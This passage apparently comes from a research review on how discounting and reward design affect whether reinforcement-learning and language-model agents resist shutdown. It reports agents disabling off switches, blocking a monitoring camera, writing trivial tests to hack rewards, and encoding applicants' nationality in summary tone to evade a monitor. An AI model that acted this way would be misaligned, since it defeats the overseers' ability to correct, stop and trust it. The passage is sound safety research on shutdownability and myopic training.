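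Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), calculated the best policy for each person's feedback in the first of these experiments. At γ = 0.99, the policy led into a loop for 38 of 39 people, and the result was similar at several other discount factors. The average response across all moves was −0.03, about as much punishment as praise. A loop can therefore have a positive total reward if praise for moving forward outweighs punishment for going back, even without a general bias towards praise.

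Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated praise as a sign that an action was correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. The dogs that treated praise as a sign usually went on to enter the house, but those that maximised reward kept collecting praise on the path, and their trainers did not reduce the praise in response. A repeat with 180 more people and no random moves by the dogs gave similar results. In Knox and Stone's grid world, by contrast, trainers of far-sighted robots turned to punishment.

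The experiment did not vary γ during live training, but it suggests that a designer can avoid the loop without shortening the horizon, by building the agent to treat praise as information. A reward-maximising agent at γ = 0 behaves much like one built this way, because it takes whichever action earns the most praise.

### An off switch and a language-model agent

In all these experiments, the trainer wanted the agent to end the episode by reaching its goal. An overseer may instead interrupt the agent before it finishes its task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) varied γ in several small grid worlds, including one with such an interruption. In that one, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but an off switch would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps.

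This task is a weak test of the horizon's effect. An ordinary agent that maximises return would disable the switch at every γ above 0, since it loses no reward by doing so. The agents in the γ comparison were also penalised for actions that changed how well they could pursue other, randomly chosen goals. Changing γ also altered that penalty, and low values of γ strongly discouraged the agents from moving at all. A clearer test would penalise disabling the switch, leave the rest of the reward function unchanged, and check whether the agent stops disabling it at the predicted break-even γ.

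In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) trained language-model agents with a bonus for gathering useful information. They multiplied the part of the bonus that came from newly found information by γ², which is 0.25 at γ = 0.5, 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 1. The table gives the average number of steps the agents took before finishing a task.

| Task | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
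|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 12.4 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 10.1 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 38.7 |
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 13.2 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 44.8 |
| Desktop computer (OSWorld) | 11.8 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

Runs were more than three times as long at γ = 1 as at γ = 0.5. In these runs, γ set the size of a bonus for exploring, so the longer runs don't show that the agents placed more value on staying active. Hua and colleagues chose 0.9 because agents with higher values collected redundant information that interfered with their decisions, while low values made the bonus too weak to encourage exploration. The experiment shows that a discount inside one part of the reward can strongly affect when an agent stops, even in a task it could finish at any time.

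## Experiments that change what ending is worth

Far-sighted robots in Knox and Stone's maze did better with the same discount factor when reaching the water led to a fresh start. A designer can therefore weaken an agent's preference for continuing without changing γ, by changing what the agent receives or expects when a run ends. Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, where standard algorithms can accidentally make ending a run attractive or unattractive.

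### Rewards with a fixed sign

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. A widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the agent alongside a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent earns more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act like the expert.

Programmers have to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. With either formula, the terminal state gets 0 by default. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that positive rewards encourage an agent to stay in the episode however badly it imitates the expert, and negative rewards encourage it to leave. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these tendencies survival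 bias and termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. The theorems about AIXI predict the same dependence on the sign of the reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, but the agent can also go back from the middle to the start. The agent earns 0.3 for moving from start to middle, 0.477 for moving from middle to goal, and about 0 for going back, which the expert never does. The two positive rewards correspond to D = 1/2 and D = 2/3, the best estimates for an agent that goes back once per run. Moves from start to middle are half of that agent's steps and half of the expert's, while the final move is a quarter of the agent's steps and half of the expert's.

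| γ | Finish directly | Go back once, then finish | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.73 | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 15.08 |

Going back gives a higher return if γ × 0.3 is greater than (1 − γ²) × 0.477, which holds above about γ = 0.73. Shortening the effective horizon therefore removes the incentive to loop only if it falls below four steps. Jena and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which every expert action gets the same reward and every other action gets 0. Looping just before the goal then gives a higher return at any γ above about 0.618, however long the route is. The threshold is higher in the three-state example because the final step has a higher reward than the others.

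Both groups also trained agents on a constant reward, which contains no information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so an agent given any constant positive reward learns to stay upright. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

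Jena and colleagues compared several rewards in five small gridworlds. In an empty room, and in a room with a key and a locked door, only success ends the episode. In the other three tasks, failure can end it too. These tasks are to open the red one of four doors, to open a red door before a blue one, and to cross a room without touching lava. Each entry in the table is the share of 60 test runs that succeeded.

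| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned terminal reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

When rewards were always positive, the agents almost never finished the task, so their episodes ran to the time limit. With a constant negative reward, they solved the empty room every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. The same reward failed every time in the task where the agent had to open the red door before the blue one, because the agent could end the episode sooner by going straight to the blue door.

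Language models can show a similar bias toward longer runs. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a model's reasoning from becoming too short by adding a reward that grew with length. The model produced repetitive nonsense until it reached the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. The proposed remedy applies the length bonus only when the final answer is correct.

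### Learning a reward for the terminal state

Kostrikov and colleagues address both biases by learning a reward for the terminal state, as for any other state. They add an input to the discriminator that marks whether a state is terminal, and the agent keeps collecting the learned reward after it reaches the terminal state. If the expert's runs end in the terminal state and the agent's don't, the discriminator assigns that state a higher reward. Ending a run adds γ r(end)/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step, where r(end) is the learned reward per step in the terminal state.

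Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the value directly from this formula made training much less stable than letting the agent learn it through ordinary updates. A likely reason is that at γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies every fluctuation in r(end) by 99.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With always-positive rewards and no learned terminal reward, the arm failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. With the method, it quickly learned to imitate them. The method also used a reward formula that can go negative, so the terminal reward may not explain all of the improvement.

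Jena and colleagues' results show a limit of this approach. Their version of the method solved the empty room every time and the key-and-door task in 83% of runs, while always-positive rewards almost never worked. But when the agent had to open the correct door out of four, it succeeded in only 26% of runs, about the rate expected from picking at random. Every door leads to the same terminal state, so a high terminal reward encourages the agent to open any of them.

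Jena and colleagues instead recommend the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Suppose an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. A loop of one wrong step and one right step then earns −R + γR, which is negative at every γ below 1, so the agent gains nothing by looping, even with a long horizon. The human trainers who created positive circuits did not meet this condition, because they punished going back less than they praised going forward.

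This formula had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all five tasks, although its lead over always-negative rewards in the four-door task was only about two runs in 60. All five tasks reward finishing, but Kostrikov and colleagues report that the same formula can cause agents to quit early in tasks that reward survival. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so most of the agent's early rewards are negative.

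In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) trained agents on ten human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. A crash normally ends the episode. When they removed all terminal states, so that episodes ended only at the time limit, GAIL's average score fell from 258 to 170, and in some runs the craft hovered at the landing site. A version of GAIL that multiplied the reward by a measure of similarity to the expert's actions scored 257 without terminal states and 263 with them.

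Wang and colleagues attribute the hovering to survival bias, but landing no longer ended the episode in the modified game, so the craft gave up no future reward by landing. They also found that GAIL's learned reward for switching off the engines after touchdown was only slightly higher than its reward for other actions, which could explain the hovering without any incentive to prolong the episode. Even with their own method, the craft alternated between landing and partial hovering during training, and they call it only a partial solution.

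### Paying the agent for what it loses

A designer could also try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by paying it what it would otherwise have earned. With an average reward of r̄ per step, the payment should be about

B = r̄ / (1 − γ)

For the cleaning robot with r̄ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the payment should be 100, or 99 if the robot also receives its usual reward for the last step. Reward centring has the same aim, but it lowers the value of continuing to that of ending.

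*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) discusses utility indifference, the general form of this proposal. It adds a correction to the agent's goals that keeps the expected utility of shutdown equal to that of staying on.

The payment is hard to get right because the formula magnifies any error in the estimated average. For example, the robot might earn 1 per step when the designer estimated 0.9.

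| γ | Correct payment | Payment offered | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, the robot would still give up as much as 10 steps' worth of reward to avoid shutdown. If the designer overestimated the average reward per step by 0.1, the reward for shutdown would be 110, and the robot would give up as much as 10 steps' worth of reward to be shut down. Thornley and colleagues warn that an agent with the goal of being shut down might misbehave so that people switch it off.

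Shortening the horizon by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the gap ten times smaller and reduces the data the designer needs. If rewards vary independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, the designer needs about 100 observations to bring the typical error in the payment down to 1 at γ = 0.9, and about 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

A precise estimate can go out of date. If the robot averages 0.5 per step when the designer sets the payment and later learns to earn 1, the payment will be 50 when it should be 100. The correct payment also depends on the robot's current state. In the loop through states A, B and C, with a fixed payment of 100 and γ = 0.99, the robot slightly prefers to continue when it is at A and to end when it is at B. The error can be large if the trained agent's choices reflect a longer horizon than the formula assumes. An agent that behaves as if γ were 0.995 values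 continuing at 200.

Even a reward that compensates the agent exactly for ending only makes ending and continuing equally valuable, so any small extra reward for either will decide its choice. Thornley and colleagues add that an agent given this reward acts as if shutdown were impossible, and therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working.

### Time limits in training

Engineers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can practise from many starting points. The learning program then has to value what would have come next. It drops the next-state term from the last update if it treats the time-out as a true ending, but keeps the term if it treats the time-out as a pause in the data. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) call keeping the term partial-episode bootstrapping in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

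The choice can greatly change the value of a running state. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and each training episode lasts 100 steps.

| How the program treats the time-out | Value with 100 steps left | With 10 steps left | With 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ending, and the robot can see the time left | 63.4 | 9.6 | 1 |
| True ending, and the robot can't see the time left | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
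| Pause, with the value carried across | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the robot can't see the time left, all 100 steps look the same to it. The learning target lacks its future term on one of those steps, so the robot learns the value it would have with a 1% risk of shutdown per step. With ten steps left, a robot that knows the time would give up at most 8.6 in reward to avoid a shutdown after the current step. A robot with the same rewards and discount factor that learned with the value carried across the time limit would give up as much as 99.

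Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a time-out as an ending only if the task stops there, and in that case telling the agent how much time is left. They show why with a task in which the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. With a fixed time limit, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't see the time can do no better than wait throughout.

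In another task, Pardo and colleagues show how the treatment of time-outs can change what an agent aims for. The agent moves around a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move costs 1, staying still costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. They trained three Q-learning agents with γ = 0.99. The agent that treated time-outs as endings without seeing the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't reach it in time. The agent that saw the time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed still. The agent that counted the estimated value of continuing past a time-out always headed for the 50.

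In Hopper, with a limit of 300 steps and the time visible, the agent learned to leap forward just before the end to gain extra distance. The leap would have led to a fall, but the agent had no further reward to lose. With γ = 1 and the time hidden, one agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

When Pardo and colleagues included the estimated value of continuing whenever an episode timed out, Hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. They found a similar benefit in a task where the agent pushes a cube to one target after another. After training on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, the agent reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than an agent that had treated time-outs as endings. An agent trained on short episodes therefore doesn't necessarily act as if its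 runs will be short.

This method relies on good estimates for the states where time runs out. Pardo and colleagues note that agents may need varied starting points to learn these estimates, since an agent that always starts in the same place may never reach some parts of a task within the time limit.

### Rewarding variety in run length

Thornley and colleagues try to remove the preference for longer runs without calculating what an ending is worth. They train an agent to choose at random between runs of different lengths, but to do as well as it can within whichever length it chooses. They define a preference as reliably choosing one option over another, and a lack of preference as choosing at random. Their target is "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run.

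Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays less for lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same task many times in a row, and for each coin of value c it receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best run of each length worth the same before the adjustment for repetition.

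Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run every time so far.

| Long runs so far | Multiplier for another long run | Multiplier for a short run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.69 |

The agent can't tell which run in the series it is playing, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half. Over 64 runs in which it always collects the maximum, choosing the long run every time earns 18.8, while choosing at random earns 66.9 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises this reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible within each.

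DReST works alongside ordinary discounting, because λ applies across runs and γ applies within each run. An agent can therefore prefer to collect coins sooner without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 in their main experiment.

In the main gridworld, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with ordinary rewards. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the choice between lengths, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each half the time. They measured usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose.

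| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An agent with a neutrality of 0.199 chooses one length about 97% of the time, while an agent with a neutrality of 0.995 chooses one about 54% of the time. The DReST agents also took about as long as the others to learn to collect coins.

DReST tolerates much larger errors than the indifference payment does. In another test, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value from 0.1 to 10 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 throughout, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. With an error this large in an indifference payment, an agent that picks the higher-valued option would make the same choice every time.

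### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing between lengths at random would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world rarely chooses the length of its run outright. It can usually only make an early or late shutdown more likely, often by giving something up. They compare an agent that chooses lengths at random but gives something up to change their probabilities to a person who decides by flipping a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour. The agent's break-even price for avoiding shutdown would then be zero, whatever its discount factor.

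Thornley and colleagues' argument assumes that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. They consider the argument plausible but "somewhat speculative", and their gridworld experiments don't test it.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the gridworld experiments to agents with neural networks, then tested DReST with language models. In gridworlds the agents had not seen before, DReST agents scored 0.75 on neutrality with the PPO algorithm and 0.77 with A2C, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0 with both. The DReST agents were also more useful than those agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. Agents with ordinary rewards did better only in the training gridworlds, which suggests that random choices during training reduced overfitting.

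For the language models, Cullen and colleagues wrote 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a choice of two shutdown times and two levels of quality for a piece of work. They fine-tuned four models with DReST and with an ordinary reward, and tested them on new kinds of work. The table shows neutrality.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
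| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case. The neutrality scores come from only eight answers per prompt, and a model choosing by fair coin toss would average about 0.90 on this measure. gpt-oss-20b's score is therefore close to the highest average that random choice could produce.

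Cullen and colleagues also gave the models a kind of choice that was absent from training. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case its work would score 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers both scores by 2. Its expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should decline, because its work would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

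Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When influencing shutdown brought only a small gain, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. So training on choices between known run lengths carried over to choices about the probability of shutdown, though only weakly in some models. These figures come from an October 2026 update. Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger models and randomised the order of the options, after finding that the order partly explained their earlier results.

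### The cost of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up the benefits of running longer when longer runs are better. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 99. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 99 coins, while one that chooses either run with equal probability collects 50 on average. Both get perfect usefulness scores because the measure only compares runs of the same length. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, though an agent equally likely to choose either length never loses more than half of what it could have collected.

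The objection also applies when the agent can only influence the probability of shutdown. If the late shutdown in Cullen and colleagues' prompt allowed work scoring 90 instead of 9, making the same sacrifice would raise the expected score from about 33 to 66, but a neutral agent would still decline to make it.

Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness within each run length because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs. They report a small "shutdownability tax", meaning that DReST agents need little extra training to become useful by this measure. Thorstad is concerned with a different loss, the work an agent doesn't do because it won't try to run longer. That loss disappears if the operators set the length of the run, and it is largest when the agent has to judge how much time a task needs. Thorstad also argues that such a loss is worth accepting only if agents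 would otherwise be likely to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, which current evidence doesn't establish.

Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup in case an agent learns the wrong goals. It would be of little use if it were as hard to instil as the right goals. They expect it to be easier, though they have not yet tested this, because a training program can measure the length of a run directly but may not reliably assess whether an agent has done complicated work well.

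## Whether short-horizon training yields a short-horizon agent

With γ = 0, the cleaning robot's training objective gives it no reason to prefer working to pressing its off switch. The trained agent may still prefer one, depending on what else shapes it and on whether the reward for the current step already reflects what comes later. Short-horizon training produces short-sighted choices in some experiments, but in others the trained agents take later steps into account even though every learner has γ = 0.

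### Choosing between another step and an answer

In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to guess a hidden target. At each step the agent either continues by calling a tool, which returns a clue but carries a penalty, or ends the episode by giving its answer.

One group of agents received a reward only for a correct final answer, reduced according to the cost of the calls. Another group received a reward after each call for how much the clue had improved its guess, with γ = 0 so that later progress did not count. Wu and colleagues then tested the agents in 1,024 situations where a planner that looks ahead to the end of the task chooses differently from one that looks only one call ahead.

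| Training reward | Agreed with the full planner | Agreed with the one-call planner |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Each step, γ = 0 | 11.4% | 86.5% |

Wu and colleagues also held a step reward fixed and varied only γ. The agents switched from agreeing mostly with the one-call planner to agreeing mostly with the full planner somewhere between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, and their choices hardly changed above about 0.95. The researchers also raised only the number of calls still allowed, from two to four. This shifted about 19% of the probability that the outcome-trained agents gave to their actions, but only 2% for the agents trained with γ = 0. Both groups kept track of the evidence about equally well, so the γ = 0 agents had the information but used it less.

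A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed the same contrast when given the task in ordinary words. This is good evidence that the training horizon can carry over to behaviour. However, the tasks are short, and no agent earned reward simply for running, so continuing was useful only for reaching a better answer.

### Myopic training with an overseer's foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents short-horizon training as a safety method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, as with γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds an approval reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The agent's foresight then comes from the overseer's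 judgement rather than from the rewards of later steps.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured their correctness but not how much of the problem they checked. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also used the reward for the code to adjust how the model wrote tests.

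After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Without information about nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by giving its summaries a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and changing the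 nationality on an application did not affect its results.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to the problem of shutdown. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in undetected, and stay active long enough to score again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the published data of the neural-network version. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never did so, and in 99.9% of runs it pushed in a single box, as the designers intended.

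Myopic training can also stop an agent from blocking the camera after it has learned to do so. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in one box. This took about as many steps as training a new agent.

The approval signal in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that pushes in only one box, so it favoured the intended ending. These results therefore reflect both a short horizon and an overseer who already prefers the run to stop.

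### Safety and the length of the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox from one step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did not block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With inaccurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, though at some horizons it still performed well without blocking. With no approval signal, agents again needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they avoided blocking better than agents with very inaccurate approval.

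The safe range also depended on how hard it was to prevent the ending. In a version where the agent had to hide the hole with up to three boxes, longer horizons remained safe when it needed more boxes. A designer can't use this result to choose a safe horizon without knowing how many steps it takes to disable a safeguard. The length of a step matters too, because an agent that can disable its off switch in one action doesn't need to plan across steps.

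Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that a shorter horizon always gives less reward or more safety. In one of their examples, a one-step agent gets a total reward of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path, and 0, 9 and −100 on the other, would produce these totals. The one-step agent takes the first path because it compares only the first rewards, 1 and 0, while the two-step agent takes the second because it compares the sums of the first two, −9 and 9. If the 100 came from a reward hack, the shorter horizon would have led to the hack.

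An agent can arrive at a long hack by accident in this way whenever its first steps earn high reward on their own. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning, since long hacks that look good at every stage should be rare. But staying on may be one of these rare cases for an agent that earns reward at each step it runs.

The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but none to influence the states and rewards of later steps. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem describes the incentives that the objective creates, and a model may have acquired other tendencies before this training.

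### Selection by a process with a longer view

Engineers often train several versions of a learner, compare them and keep the best. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such selection can bring back long-term behaviour in learners with γ = 0.

Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

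| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that maximises discounted return should therefore cooperate only if γ is above 0.5, and one with γ = 0 should always defect. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method and γ = 0 almost always defected.

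Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacement was frequent. Each learner still had γ = 0, but those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when the learners were compared, so the method copied them.

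Cooperation appeared even when replacement took place after every step, so a longer view in the outer process was not the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is probably collecting the benefit. Selection based only on the latest reward can therefore favour cooperators. To separate the two causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over a set number of steps. This learner produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

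Correlation between successive actions can mislead even a single learner. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning five times with γ = 0 and no outer process, and in three runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current action usually matched its last one, so it mostly compared a reward of 0 for repeated cooperation with −0.5 for repeated defection. Its estimates therefore still favoured cooperation, the far-sighted action, although setting γ to 0 had removed future reward from the learning target.

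None of these agents could be shut down, but the same process could favour agents that keep running. In a hypothetical example, 100 cleaning robots have γ = 0, and half always work while half press the off switch on the first step. Both actions earn a reward of 1 on that step, so the robots' own learning favours neither. Over 100 steps, however, the workers earn 100 in total and the others earn 1. If an engineer compares these totals and replaces the worst 20 robots with copies of the best in each round, the number of workers rises from 50 to 70, then 90, then 100. Every robot then keeps running, although γ is still 0.

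Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, but with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation remained as high as 20%. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommending an article changed readers' interests and affected who kept using the service. In that simulation, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner but also changed the readers faster.

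Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this kind of argument to the selection of advanced AI systems. It compares motivations by how much influence they would have over an AI's behaviour in deployment. Motivations to gain that influence are among those that do best, as are motivations to bring about something that follows from it. The paper argues about what selection favours and does not measure how strongly selection acts on myopic agents. Still, its argument suggests looking beyond γ to how developers decide which model to keep.

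### Foresight in the approval signal

An overseer's approval is useful to a myopic agent because it contains a forecast. The forecast can also contain the value of staying on.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the value of the next state under the best far-sighted policy, a MONA agent chooses as well as that policy. For the cleaning robot, with values calculated at γ = 0.99, this approval would be 99 for working (the value of "on" after one step of discounting) and 0 for pressing the switch. A robot with γ = 0 would then give up as much as 99 to stay on, the same as an ordinary robot with γ = 0.99.

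The forecast can be implicit. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It was still trained on one step at a time, but the reward for each step now depended on the loan decision that followed.

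They recommend that the overseer judge whether a plan seems good without seeing its results. The safest version rewards only actions that would help the overseer complete the task personally. A less restrictive version lets the overseer predict how useful the action will be to the agent. But an overseer who plays out each action to the end and rewards the outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

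Some methods for training language-model agents use later results to compute the training signal for each step. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes one that uses hindsight to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. A 3-billion-parameter model trained stably and effectively on these signals alone, without a reward for the whole episode. Training that scores each step separately can therefore teach long-run behaviour, even though it looks myopic.

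Whether the robot accepts shutdown depends mainly on what the overseer approves of. The robot learns to stay on if the overseer rewards it for staying available for tomorrow's work, and to stop if the overseer rewards it for accepting a shutdown request. The overseer's judgements have more effect when γ = 0, because later rewards then carry no weight.

### When value becomes part of the reward

A reward function can come to include the value of expected future rewards without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines reward functions learned from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a robot may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. A standard learning method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within each clip, so the learned function rewards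 the promising position itself.

They call the result conflation. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if, apart from a change of unit and zero point,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

Here β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1, and V is the differential value under the best policy. They prove that the standard method can reach the extreme case. If people compare single moves by reward plus the value of the state reached, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

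Their main example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward M. From the common state, an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or move on to the goal. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves, and the worst stays in the intermediate state, losing 1 at every step.

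With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages about 0.19 per step. The differential value of the intermediate state is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state, because the goal is only one move away. If the common state's value is set to zero, conflation of 10% changes the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to −0.9 + 1.86, or about 0.96. An agent that maximises this learned reward stays there for ever, since going round the loop would average only about 0.21. The agent starts to prefer staying at a β of about 6%. The main theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal under the learned reward.

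Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and finishing the level ended the game. With a learned reward, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The same problem can arise when the goal is shutdown itself. The agent then stays active because it is rewarded for being close to shutdown while still running, rather than as a means to later achievements.

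### Lowering the discount factor before or after

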